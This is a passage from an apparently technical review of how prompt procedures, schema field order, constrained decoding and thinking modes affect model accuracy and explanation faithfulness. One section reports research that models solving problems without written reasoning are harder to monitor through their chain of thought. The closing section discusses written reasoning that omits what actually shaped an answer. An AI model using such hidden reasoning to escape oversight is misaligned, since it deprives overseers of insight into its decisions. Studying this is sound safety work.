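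A procedure's content can also make answers worse. Another prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable and to check whether their answer would still work. It barely changed R1's accuracy when the constraint applied, but when the constraint was absent, R1 acted as if it applied 31 percentage points more often. A test with only car-wash questions would have missed this.

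In the repeat of Jo's experiment, Claude stated the constraint in all 100 replies, so STAR probably did more than make Claude favour driving. Jo didn't test whether Claude would tell someone to walk if they only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash.

### Named procedures on standard benchmarks

Yin and Carenini compared four procedures with a plain prompt on five benchmarks. Their own procedure, intentional analysis, opens the reply with "Let's analyze the intent of the question and then answer." Llama 3 8B averaged 56.8% with the plain prompt. It averaged 59.3% when it first recalled similar problems, 60.1% with plan-then-solve, 60.4% with "Let's think step by step" and 61.1% with intentional analysis.

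The procedures beat the plain prompt by 2.4 to 4.3 points but differed from one another by less than 2 points, so most of the gain evidently comes from something they share. Intentional analysis beat thinking step by step by 0.7 points, slightly less than the 0.8-point spread among six wordings of intentional analysis. All six wordings beat the one step-by-step wording, though some also included a request for logical reasoning.

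The heuristic templates may all delay the answer. Yin and Carenini report that with the plain prompt, the model often rushed to a conclusion and then justified it, so their baseline is partly an answer-first template. Length may be another feature the heuristic templates share.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, plain prompt → intentional analysis | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.7% → 69.3% | 168 → 201 |
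| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 76.9% → 79.4% | 58 → 71 |
| Bamboogle (questions that combine facts) | 44.8% → 46.9% | 121 → 81 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 56.0% → 61.2% | 128 → 152 |
| MBPP (Python programming) | 38.7% → 48.9% | 210 → 428 |

The biggest gain came on the programming tasks, where replies doubled in length. Putting the answer later probably did not cause this gain, because even the plain prompt asked for the final code at the end. The other three procedures raised scores on the same tasks by 7 to 9 points, so the focus on intent explains little of the gain. The apparent gain on Bamboogle, where replies did not get longer, amounts to fewer than three of its 125 questions.

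The clearest sign that content matters comes from tasks where intentional analysis failed. It lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on puzzles about how people judge causation, in which a short story describes a character's actions. Yin and Carenini suspected that the character's intent mattered more in these puzzles than the intent behind the question. Telling the model to analyse the character's intent instead gained 3 points in a small trial. This instruction changes what the model considers but leaves the form of the procedure almost the same.

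Intentional analysis also helped newer models on Bamboogle and GPQA. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.7% to 71.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 2 points or less. But step-by-step reasoning had already raised GPT-5.2 to 69.9%. The two sets have 323 questions in total, so a lead of 1 or 2 points over step-by-step reasoning means only a few more correct answers.

Plan-then-solve also depends on the solving step. Sprague and colleagues found that a plan brings little benefit unless the model then works through it.

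Roles and rules of thumb specify even less. Jo's role prompt made Claude's replies slower and apparently longer, and none were correct, but a test on one question can't show that roles are useless. The value of a rule of thumb depends on the task. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying metaphors varied widely, and that an instruction to think divergently helped. They also trained a small network to choose an instruction, a number of steps and a level of randomness for each question, and it beat fixed prompts on average. The network adjusts all three together, so the gain can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

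### Legal outlines

Prompts for legal questions now commonly use lawyers' four-part outline of issue, rule, application and conclusion. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) cites Yu and colleagues (2022) as evidence that such prompts can improve answers about whether a statute supports a claim. This is a different team from the one that studied diffusion models.

More recent models seem to gain little. Nguyen and colleagues compared the outline with a plain prompt on 264 questions of this kind. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points for two Qwen models, and rose by 1.1 for a smaller Qwen and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest change is about three questions. These are yes-or-no questions about one or two short articles, so the models may already have been finding and applying the rule without an outline.

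Outlines have larger effects on long cases, though not always good ones. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models the facts of Chinese insider-trading cases. The plain prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning with final conclusions. A second prompt added a fixed sequence of steps from legal experts, from how the inside information arose, through who knew it and how they traded, to the penalty. Since both prompts asked for reasoning and conclusions, the comparison mainly tests the steps' content, though the length of the replies could also differ.

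The main measure was recall, the share of the experts' recorded reasoning elements that appeared in the reply. A second measure was DeepSeek-R1's grade for logical quality.

| Model | Recall, plain prompt → fixed outline | Quality score, plain prompt → fixed outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% → 71.8% | 68.5 → 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5% → 58.9% | 58.1 → 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7% → 62.3% | 80.0 → 68.1 |
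| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8% → 58.6% | 94.8 → 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7% → 55.5% | 93.7 → 59.9 |

Recall rose for 13 of the 19 models, but the average gain across all 19 was less than 1 point. The losses are surprising because the outline lists the kinds of element that recall counts. R1 graded its own replies, which may have inflated its score under the plain prompt, but self-grading can't explain why its recall also fell. Neither the score nor recall shows whether the verdict was right.

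According to the legal experts who read the replies, the fixed outline pulled reasoning models away from their usual approach and led them to misapply provisions and invent analysis. A third prompt, which had each model write its own outline and then follow it, worked better than the fixed outline. The experts found the same seven core legal elements, in varying arrangements, in the outlines that three of the models wrote, so those models evidently knew what to cover without a list. A fixed outline is more useful to a model that would otherwise leave something out, as Claude left out the car.

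## Does the order of fields in a required data format matter?

A required data format can force a model to answer before it reasons, just as an answer-first template does. Only a few small tests have swapped the fields. Putting the reasoning first raised accuracy by 13 points on reasoning puzzles in one test but made little difference to naming the style of a painting in another. Requiring a format also lowers accuracy whatever the order, usually by a few points for small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and by close to zero for most recent closed models. All these experiments concern fields for reasoning, and none moved a field for quotations or line numbers.

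### How a schema fixes the order

Programs that use a model's replies often need them as JSON, so that they can look up each value by the name of its field, called a key. A JSON schema lists the keys a reply must have and what each may contain. Two schemas for the ferry question could look like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
   "answer":    {"enum": ["yes", "no"]}},
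 "required": ["reasoning", "answer"]}
```

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "answer":    {"enum": ["yes", "no"]},
   "reasoning": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["answer", "reasoning"]}
```

A program that reads the finished record gets the same two values either way. But if an autoregressive model writes the fields in the order listed, the first schema is a reasoning-first template and the second is an answer-first one.

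A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with constrained decoding. Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid reply and sets the probability of all the others to zero:

$$p_{\text{con}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is valid after } x_{<i}]$$

The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. If the software enforces the second schema in the order shown, the reply must begin with `{"answer": "`, and the model must choose "yes" or "no" before it has written anything about public holidays. With the first schema, the model can work through the timetable before choosing. But it can also leave the reasoning field almost empty, because a schema can require text but not a sound argument.

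Commercial services offer a setting called JSON mode, which makes the model write valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema, so the model may put the keys in either order. Stricter settings also enforce the schema.

### Two tests that swapped the fields

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, gave GPT-4o reasoning puzzles from the LiveBench benchmark under two schemas that differed only in the order of "reasoning" and "answer". Over three runs, GPT-4o got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The test used JSON mode, so the program checked the order of the keys in each reply and retried if the order was wrong.

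Judging from the percentages, the test had about 50 questions. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap (35–58% and 23–45%), but both schemas were tested on the same questions, so comparing them question by question is more informative. That comparison gave a p-value below 0.01, which means a gap this large would be unlikely if the order made no difference.

The order may not explain the whole gap. The sample question includes an instruction to think step by step and then give the answer in bold, which contradicts the answer-first schema. A model that followed this instruction could have put its reasoning in the answer field, and the program would have marked the reply wrong because it accepted only an exact match.

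An undated blog post, *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, found a much smaller effect. Four OpenAI models were given paintings and had to name the style of each. In a harder version, they had to add two to the style's number and pick the string with that many letters from a list of 30 random strings.

| Model | Style, answer first → reasoning first | Style and string, answer first → reasoning first |
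|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% → 50.4% | 7.8% → 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.6% → 45.2% | 3.9% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.6% → 51.0% | 7.0% → 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.1% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 7.9% |

The first result is unsurprising, since naming a style is mostly recognition, and order also has little effect on such questions in free-text tests. The harder version should have shown an effect if the reasoning field had helped, but most models scored only slightly above the roughly 3% expected from guessing, in either order. They would have scored between 40% and 50% if they had found the right string whenever they named the right style, so they evidently struggled to count the letters of random strings even with space to reason. Only GPT-4.1-mini improved much, and the post gives no margins of error.

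### Software that changes the order

Software can change the order of the fields a developer specifies. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* (2024), Castillo tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with a schema that put "reasoning" before "answer". Accuracy was more than 10 points lower than with free text on all three tasks. The software was sorting the keys alphabetically, which put "answer" first. To confirm this, Castillo generated 100 random schemas, and every reply had its keys in alphabetical order.

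Renaming "answer" to "solution" put the reasoning first again and removed the drop on two of the tasks. On the third, which involves tracking objects as people swap them, Gemini still scored 86% with the enforced schema and 97% with free text. When Gemini instead had to reply by calling a function, the order of the keys was less predictable, and Castillo found no way to control it.

Whether sorting keys alphabetically does any harm depends on their names. In *Issue with Key Ordering in Controlled Generation on Gemini 1.5*, a post on Google's developer forum, JT reported a case where the key for a country's code ended in "iso_code" and the key for the reasoning behind it ended in "reasoning", and sorting put the code first. Sorting would also have reversed the evidence-first reply about the vegan and the brandade, because "answer" comes before "lines". It would not have changed the order of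 a schema with the keys "evidence" and "verdict".

Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the API now keeps the schema's key order for Gemini 2.5 and all later models, including through the interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, also states that outputs follow the schema's order. Developers using older models or other software should still check the order in the raw text of a few replies, because it is no longer visible once a program has loaded the reply and looked up its fields by name.

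### Adding a reasoning field before the answer

In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) tested a reasoning field on newer models. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages by how they were argued. A message could state its conclusion before or after the reason for it, give no reason, or give only a reason and let the reader infer the conclusion. Lin called these four categories tomil, varek, selmo and drava so that the names wouldn't hint at their definitions. Without definitions, most models scored near the 25% expected from guessing.

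Lin tested ten configurations of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some with built-in reasoning switched on. Each answered every question five times. In the main comparison, the definitions appeared only in the schema's description of the label field. One schema asked for the label alone, and the other required a reasoning field before it. Five configurations scored between 98% and 100% with the label alone, so they had little room to improve. The table shows the other five.

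| Model | Label only | Reasoning field, then label | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 97.9% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4, no built-in reasoning | 80.0% | 100% | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 77.5% | 23.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no built-in reasoning | 82.9% | 97.5% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 81.7% | 99.2% | 17.5 |

These gains are large, even though 15 points is only seven of 48 messages. They are also larger than the gains from moving the definitions to the system prompt, which added 11 to 13 points for the two GPT models and almost nothing for the Claude models.

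The last row is the most surprising, because medium reasoning alone didn't improve Sonnet's score but the extra field did. Lin concludes that the benefit comes from how the schema organises the task, and not just from extra computation. Alternatively, Sonnet may have hardly used its built-in reasoning on messages this short, while the required field made it write something about each one. Switching on built-in reasoning without the extra field raised GPT-5.4's score from 80% to 100%.

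Lin's experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding a reasoning field from the effect of its position, because no condition placed the field after the label. A reasoning field might help even there, since Sin and colleagues found that asking for a justification can improve an answer given before the justification. A third schema with the label first and the reasoning second would separate the two effects. Its accuracy should stay close to the label-only score if position matters, whereas accuracy should rise in both orders if asking for reasoning is enough.

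*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) made a similar comparison on hard competition problems and also left out the reversed order. The long schema in the last column has fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach and the checked steps before the final answer.

| Model | Free text | Answer field only | Reasoning field, then answer | Long schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
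| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 36.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.0% |

GPT-4o lost 39 points when the format had only an answer field, which left no room for reasoning, and lost none when a reasoning field came first. The other models lost little even with only an answer field. Fan requested JSON in the prompt but didn't enforce it, so those models may have written out their reasoning before the JSON began.

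When forced to reply with a function call, GPT-4o-mini wrote only the contents of the call, with no reasoning before it, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

### Names and descriptions can also change the answer

A field's name, or key, can act as an instruction as well as determine the field's place in alphabetical order, because the model reads each key before it writes the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this with seven small open-weight models. Le kept the reasoning field before the answer field and changed the reasoning key from "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

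Changing only the key enforced by the decoder raised accuracy on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, by 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it by 12.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B. In all seven models, the change was larger than expected from the choice of questions alone. Results were weaker on Math500, except for one reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 41.8% to 24.0%.

The largest losses probably occurred because the prompt still described a field called "steps" while the decoder forced the model to write the longer key. When Le used the longer key in both places, six of the seven models scored 3 to 14 points higher on GSM8K than with "steps" in both, including the Llama model that had lost 12 points. The reasoning model's score on Math500 rose to 47.4%. A developer who renames a field would normally change it in both places, so these figures are a better guide to practice.

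The description attached to a field can matter as much as its name. In another of Lin's tests, the system prompt gave the correct definitions of the four labels, but the schema put them in the wrong places. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, well below chance, so it was mostly following the schema. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73%, while GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points.

A test of field order should therefore keep the names and descriptions the same and set the order directly. Castillo's change from "answer" to "solution" altered both the wording and the order. The original drop of more than 10 points is still hard to attribute to the word "answer", since the word didn't lower scores with the free-text prompts.

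### What the format itself costs

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the possibility that structured formats harm reasoning. It compared free text, instructions to use a format, JSON mode, and free-text answers converted to a format afterwards. Models generally did worse with stricter formats on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

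Some of the damage came from the order of the fields. When the task was to join the last letters of several names, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the answer before the reason, although the researchers had intended the opposite. Comparing free text with JSON mode therefore also meant comparing reasoning-first replies with answer-first ones.

Their later results for GPT-4o-mini also suggest that strictness wasn't the main problem. A strictly enforced schema scored higher than the looser JSON mode by 5 points on arithmetic, 5 on tracking shuffled objects and 10 on joining letters. Compared with free text, it scored 3 points lower on arithmetic, 1 point lower on shuffled objects and 3 points higher on joining letters.

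Kurt's *Say What You Mean* is a sharp reply on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has an interest in the result. Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON-mode prompt for the letter task told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool, schema or JSON. He also showed that one set of recorded free-text replies scored anywhere from 35% to 61%, depending on how a program extracted the answers.

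Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured replies scored slightly higher than unstructured ones: 78% against 77% on arithmetic, 77% against 73% on joining letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. The criticism of the original prompts is convincing, but these small gains don't show that structure improves reasoning. The 4-point gap on the letter task is only six questions out of 150. Both prompts for that task asked for JSON, so the comparison shows that enforcing JSON did no visible harm once the prompt had requested it, but not whether the request itself did harm.

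In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured those two losses separately. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions, logic puzzles and writing, and compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The mathematics formats shown in the paper put the reasoning before the answer, so the losses in mathematics are in addition to any effect of order.

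For six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the three reasoning tests by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues also checked each combination of model, test and format, with and without enforcement. Of the 144 results, 72 were significantly worse than free text and 4 were significantly better. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, roughly half in each direction. The losses were concentrated in mathematics, where 40 of 48 results were significantly worse, while most of the science results showed no clear change.

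*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that enforcing a format makes little difference once the prompt has asked for it. Four models turned requests into orders with items and quantities. Enforcing the schema changed the share of orders with the right content by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points, and only the smallest model's 2-point gain was statistically significant. An order can fit the schema and still be wrong. With the schema enforced, Llama 3.1 8B got the content right only 36% of the time.

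Shortened reasoning is a plausible reason why merely asking for a format lowers accuracy, though the evidence is a correlation. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, typically by about 160 tokens. Models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer.

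Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. When models answered in free text and converted the reply to the required format in a second call, they did significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in 2. Built-in reasoning before the formatted reply helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Some models scored several points higher with the second call than with free text alone, so the extra call probably did more than undo the harm of the format. For example, it may have let the model complete or correct its first answer.

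The two stages don't always need separate calls. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose letting the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, then switching on constrained decoding in the same reply.

Among the closed models, Lee and colleagues found little or no loss from requesting a format for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. When XML was enforced on mathematics, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders instead of answers, though it did well with enforced JSON.

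Fan found that Haiku lost 36 points on hard mathematics with the long schema, which seems to contradict the earlier result for that model. But Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's structured replies reached that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrank to about 5 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points without reaching the limit, so the limit can't explain every loss. These figures need some caution because Sonnet's score fell from 93% to between 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the long-schema test with the same prompt. Fan attributes this drop to a change in the company's service.

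The strongest model Fan tested, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, when it had to use JSON. The drop is seven problems out of 133 and could be chance (p = 0.09), but it leaves open the possibility that closed models show no loss on most tests because those are too easy for them.

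## Does the order still matter for models that think before they reply?

The order of the visible reply probably matters much less when a model has already thought about the question. The model may have reached its answer thousands of tokens earlier, in reasoning the reader never sees, so the visible order mainly affects presentation. Without that earlier thinking, answering first can still make answers much worse, even for models from 2025 and 2026. Very few experiments vary both the visible order and the thinking setting, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary only one.

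Let $h$ be the hidden reasoning. With thinking on, an answer-first template makes the model draw $h$ from $p(h \mid q)$, then the answer from $p(a \mid q, h)$, then the visible explanation from $p(r \mid q, h, a)$. A reasoning-first template swaps the last two steps, so the answer comes from $p(a \mid q, h, r)$. If the hidden reasoning has already reached a conclusion, the model only has to copy it, and

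$$p(a \mid q, h, r) \approx p(a \mid q, h)$$

The two orders should then nearly always give the same answer. The answers could still differ if the visible steps corrected a mistake in the hidden reasoning or introduced a new one. The template is also part of the prompt, so asking for the answer in the first sentence of the reply might change how long the model thinks.

An answer can depend heavily on the reasoning before it, as *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* shows for models that turn camera images into driving or robot actions. Replacing a model's reasoning with an incorrect trace, while keeping the model and images the same, cut its F1 score on navigation decisions from 72.1% to 11.8%. Yet models trained to act first and explain afterwards did better than those that reasoned first or didn't reason at all. This is evidence for answering first, but those models wrote their reasoning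 after the decision, whereas a chatbot given an answer-first prompt still does its hidden reasoning before it replies. The training also differed, so the order may not explain the whole gain.

### Thinking off, thinking on, or left to the model

With thinking off, a reasoning model should behave like the ordinary autoregressive models in the earlier experiments. With thinking on, the hidden reasoning normally comes before the visible reply, whichever order the template specifies. Some models switch thinking on or off themselves, so their replies to one set of questions can include both cases.

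Suppose that such a model thinks about a share $t$ of the questions. If answering first costs $c_0$ points on the questions it doesn't think about and $c_1$ on the rest, the overall cost is

$$c = (1 - t)\,c_0 + t\,c_1$$

For example, a model that skips thinking on 20% of questions, losing 40 points on those and 1 point on the others, loses 8.8 points overall, an average that describes neither group. The loss would be much smaller if the model skipped thinking only on questions it could answer without it, but it may not always judge correctly which questions those are. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, reports more consistent results from telling a model to "think hard" than from letting it decide.

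### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have published a full test, which would ask a model the same questions in both visible orders, with thinking off and with thinking on. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests six models on yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions, and open-ended mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH. It compares thinking on with thinking off (or at its minimum, for Gemini 3 Flash). With thinking off, it also tests the effect of adding an instruction to think step by step or to give only the answer.

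For three sizes of Qwen3 and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers also started the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an open answer box for the model to fill. They scored the contents of that first box and ignored any later correction. The table gives the average accuracy of these four models with thinking off.

| Question type | No further instruction | Told to give only the answer | Reply forced to open with the answer |
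|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

The 51-point loss on open-ended mathematics shows that answering first can still greatly reduce the accuracy of recent models that haven't thought beforehand. But some of that loss may come from the method. On yes-or-no questions, telling models to give only the answer removed nearly all visible reasoning without lowering accuracy, so the further 9-point loss in the last column can't come from a lack of written reasoning. Some models left the first box empty, failed to close it, or put their working inside it. The unusual opening may also have made their answers less accurate.

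The figures in the first column are high partly because switching thinking off doesn't stop a model from reasoning. Together, the six models wrote out reasoning before the answer in 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and almost every reply to an open-ended one. Even when told to give only the answer, they wrote out reasoning in 62% of their open-ended replies. The middle column therefore understates how much worse models do when they answer without any written reasoning.

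The form of the question also affects how often a model writes out its reasoning. Lei and colleagues took numerical questions from two multiple-choice tests and rewrote them as yes-or-no and open-ended questions. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning in 37% of replies when it had to check a proposed answer, 87% when it had to choose among options, and 90% when it had to produce the number. So a small loss from answering first on yes-or-no questions doesn't reliably predict the loss on open-ended ones, even on the same subject.

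Sin and colleagues tested answer-first replies with thinking on, which Lei and colleagues did not. The three commercial models they tested this way scored 94–98% on GSM8K after thinking briefly. They didn't run the reasoning-first version, but it could have raised those scores by at most 2 to 6 points, to 100%. So answering first can't have lowered these models' scores on school arithmetic by much once they had thought.

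Harder tests leave more room for improvement. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, two of these models still scored below 70% after thinking, so visible reasoning might have helped. Lin found that a reasoning field improved Claude Sonnet 4.6 even with built-in reasoning on, which is another reason not to assume that the effect is zero.

Other aspects of format can keep their effect when a model thinks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varied how sources in the prompt presented their findings, and tested three Claude models and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. Sources with implausible numbers influenced the models almost as much as sound ones, while sources with implausible methods hardly influenced them. Both patterns appeared in all four models at both settings, though thinking changed the size of the presentation effect differently in each. This effect comes from the input,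 and hidden reasoning can't make up for a bad source as it can for a missing explanation, so the result is a poor basis for predicting the effect of output order. A test of output order would still need to compare the same models with thinking on and off, as this study did.

### Asking for steps now adds less

Many models now write out their reasoning without being asked, so asking for it adds less. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, using three models that do no hidden thinking. They gave each model the problem alone, then the same problem with "Let's think step by step".

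| Model | Bare problem | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% |

An example from Pushkin and colleagues suggests why Llama gained the most. The problem asks how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after a spill. Mathstral worked through it in six steps and reached the right answer, 15 litres. Llama opened with "16 liters", although the prompt hadn't asked it to answer first, then calculated 15 in its explanation and returned to 16. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the difference, and they note that Llama sometimes reasons well without prompting.

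Reasoning is still valuable even when prompting for it adds little. The step-by-step prompt added only 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but the same model lost 67 points when Yu and colleagues told it to answer first. The prompt adds little because the model would reason anyway, whereas an answer-first template stops it from reasoning before it answers.

Solved examples in the prompt are a standard way to elicit reasoning, but they now hurt some models' performance. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset, nearly 10 points below its score when given only the problem. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having to adapt to someone else's style and format. They report a similar loss for Qwen, with a best score of 83.4%, but their table also includes a score of 87.6% from a different way of extracting the answer. Qwen may therefore have lost only 1 point.

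Visible reasoning does not fully replace built-in thinking either. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared how well models with and without thinking judge other models' replies. Better prompts helped the models without thinking, but less than thinking did. On a multilingual test, a thinking model scored 84.5 and its non-thinking counterpart 75.6.

The claim that step-by-step prompts lower accuracy is uncertain for models that already think. The life-science guide cites a drop of up to 36.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview, but the drop is relative to a different model, GPT-4o, so it can't show what effect the prompt had.

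### Harder problems without written steps

Even without hidden reasoning, answering first should do less harm as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this ability at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* because a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning is harder to monitor. They found that the ability improves as a model's perplexity falls, and with some changes in architecture.

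Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Pretraining loss falls when a model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next. OpenAI has published the loss for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Models may therefore also be improving quickly at reasoning they don't write out, but this is an extrapolation, because the test text came from OpenAI's own code and the loss doesn't measure problem solving directly.

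At least one test has directly measured a large jump in the mathematics that models can do without writing any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same test only managed problems that would take such a student at most 6 minutes. The test is part of wider work by the UK AI Security Institute, which finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that people are losing some of their ways of overseeing AI systems.

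Architecture could be part of the reason for the jump. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more calculations in sequence before it has to write anything. If the report is right, the limit on serial computation that makes written steps so useful is looser for this model than for earlier ones.

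In the invented arithmetic case from earlier, reasoning first raised accuracy from 30% to 79.4%. If accuracy when answering first rises to 80% and the written reasoning stays the same, that gain disappears. But a better model should also reason better in writing. If 95% of its rationales are sound instead of 80%, reasoning first gives 93.4% accuracy, still 13 points higher than answering first. Problems that are too long to solve without written steps will continue to show a large gap, so answering first could cause no loss of accuracy in a test on school arithmetic but a severe loss in one on research problems.

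### Which older results still apply

In an autoregressive model, an explanation written after the answer can't affect that answer, whatever the settings. The large losses on arithmetic also occur in many current models with thinking off, but their size differs between models. Qwen2.5-7B's 67-point loss is therefore no estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and it is almost no evidence about a model that has thought before replying. The large gains from chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 have the same limits, because they came from models that wrote only an answer unless the prompt showed them how to reason.

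The small differences on questions about knowledge, common misconceptions and short texts will probably stay small, since those questions depended little on written reasoning. The better order is less likely to stay the same. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher on TruthfulQA when it answered first, but that result covers only one 2024 model, and newer models need to be tested separately.

A study of answer order therefore has to report whether thinking was on, because the same model can behave very differently with and without it. That setting alone isn't enough, since models can differ widely in how much they think when it is on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models answered moral questions with thinking on. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. If an answer-first template hurt Claude more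 than Qwen3.5 in such a test, the reason might be that Claude had hardly thought.

Some models can't be tested both with and without thinking. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school entrance test, only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had a setting that turned thinking off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

Where developers can set a limit on thinking, researchers can treat it as a dose. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) does this with budgets from zero up to a natural stop, under a cap of 8,192 tokens. For a budget of $B$ tokens, its statistical models use

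$$x = \log_2(B + 1)$$

so that no thinking counts as 0 and each doubling of a large budget adds about 1. The questions concern how models read words such as "some". "Some elephants are mammals" is literally true, but many people take it to imply that some elephants aren't. In most of the models, more thinking made this implied reading less common for "some", "or" or both. Thinking can evidently change answers that need no calculation, so an experiment on output order should hold the budget fixed, or record the tokens each reply actually used. Running both visible orders at several budgets would show how much thinking it takes before the order stops mattering.

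## Does the order decide whether the explanation is the real reason?

The order determines whether an explanation could have influenced the answer, but not whether it is the real reason. An explanation that follows the answer came too late to cause it, but may still describe the causes correctly. Reasoning that precedes the answer may have produced it, or may only justify a choice the model had already made. Very few studies directly compare the process faithfulness of the two orders, and they are too small to show which is more faithful. Nearly all the evidence concerns written reasoning rather than quotations.

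### What each order makes possible

In the earlier ferry example, the passenger's remark, "I expect I'll have missed it", makes the model answer "No". If the model answers first, the timetable argument that follows can't have caused that answer. The model could still, in principle, truthfully add that it went along with the passenger's guess, because later tokens can draw on the hidden states it computed while producing the answer.

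If the model reasons first, the remark can influence the answer through the reasoning. It might lead the model to look for the earliest sailing, argue from that, and conclude "No". The answer then depends on the written argument, but the argument leaves out the remark that shaped it.

So an explanation can fail in two separate ways. The answer may not depend on it, or the answer may depend on something else that it omits. If $r'$ is an altered version of the written reasoning $r$, the answer depends on the reasoning when

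$$p(a \mid q, r) \neq p(a \mid q, r')$$

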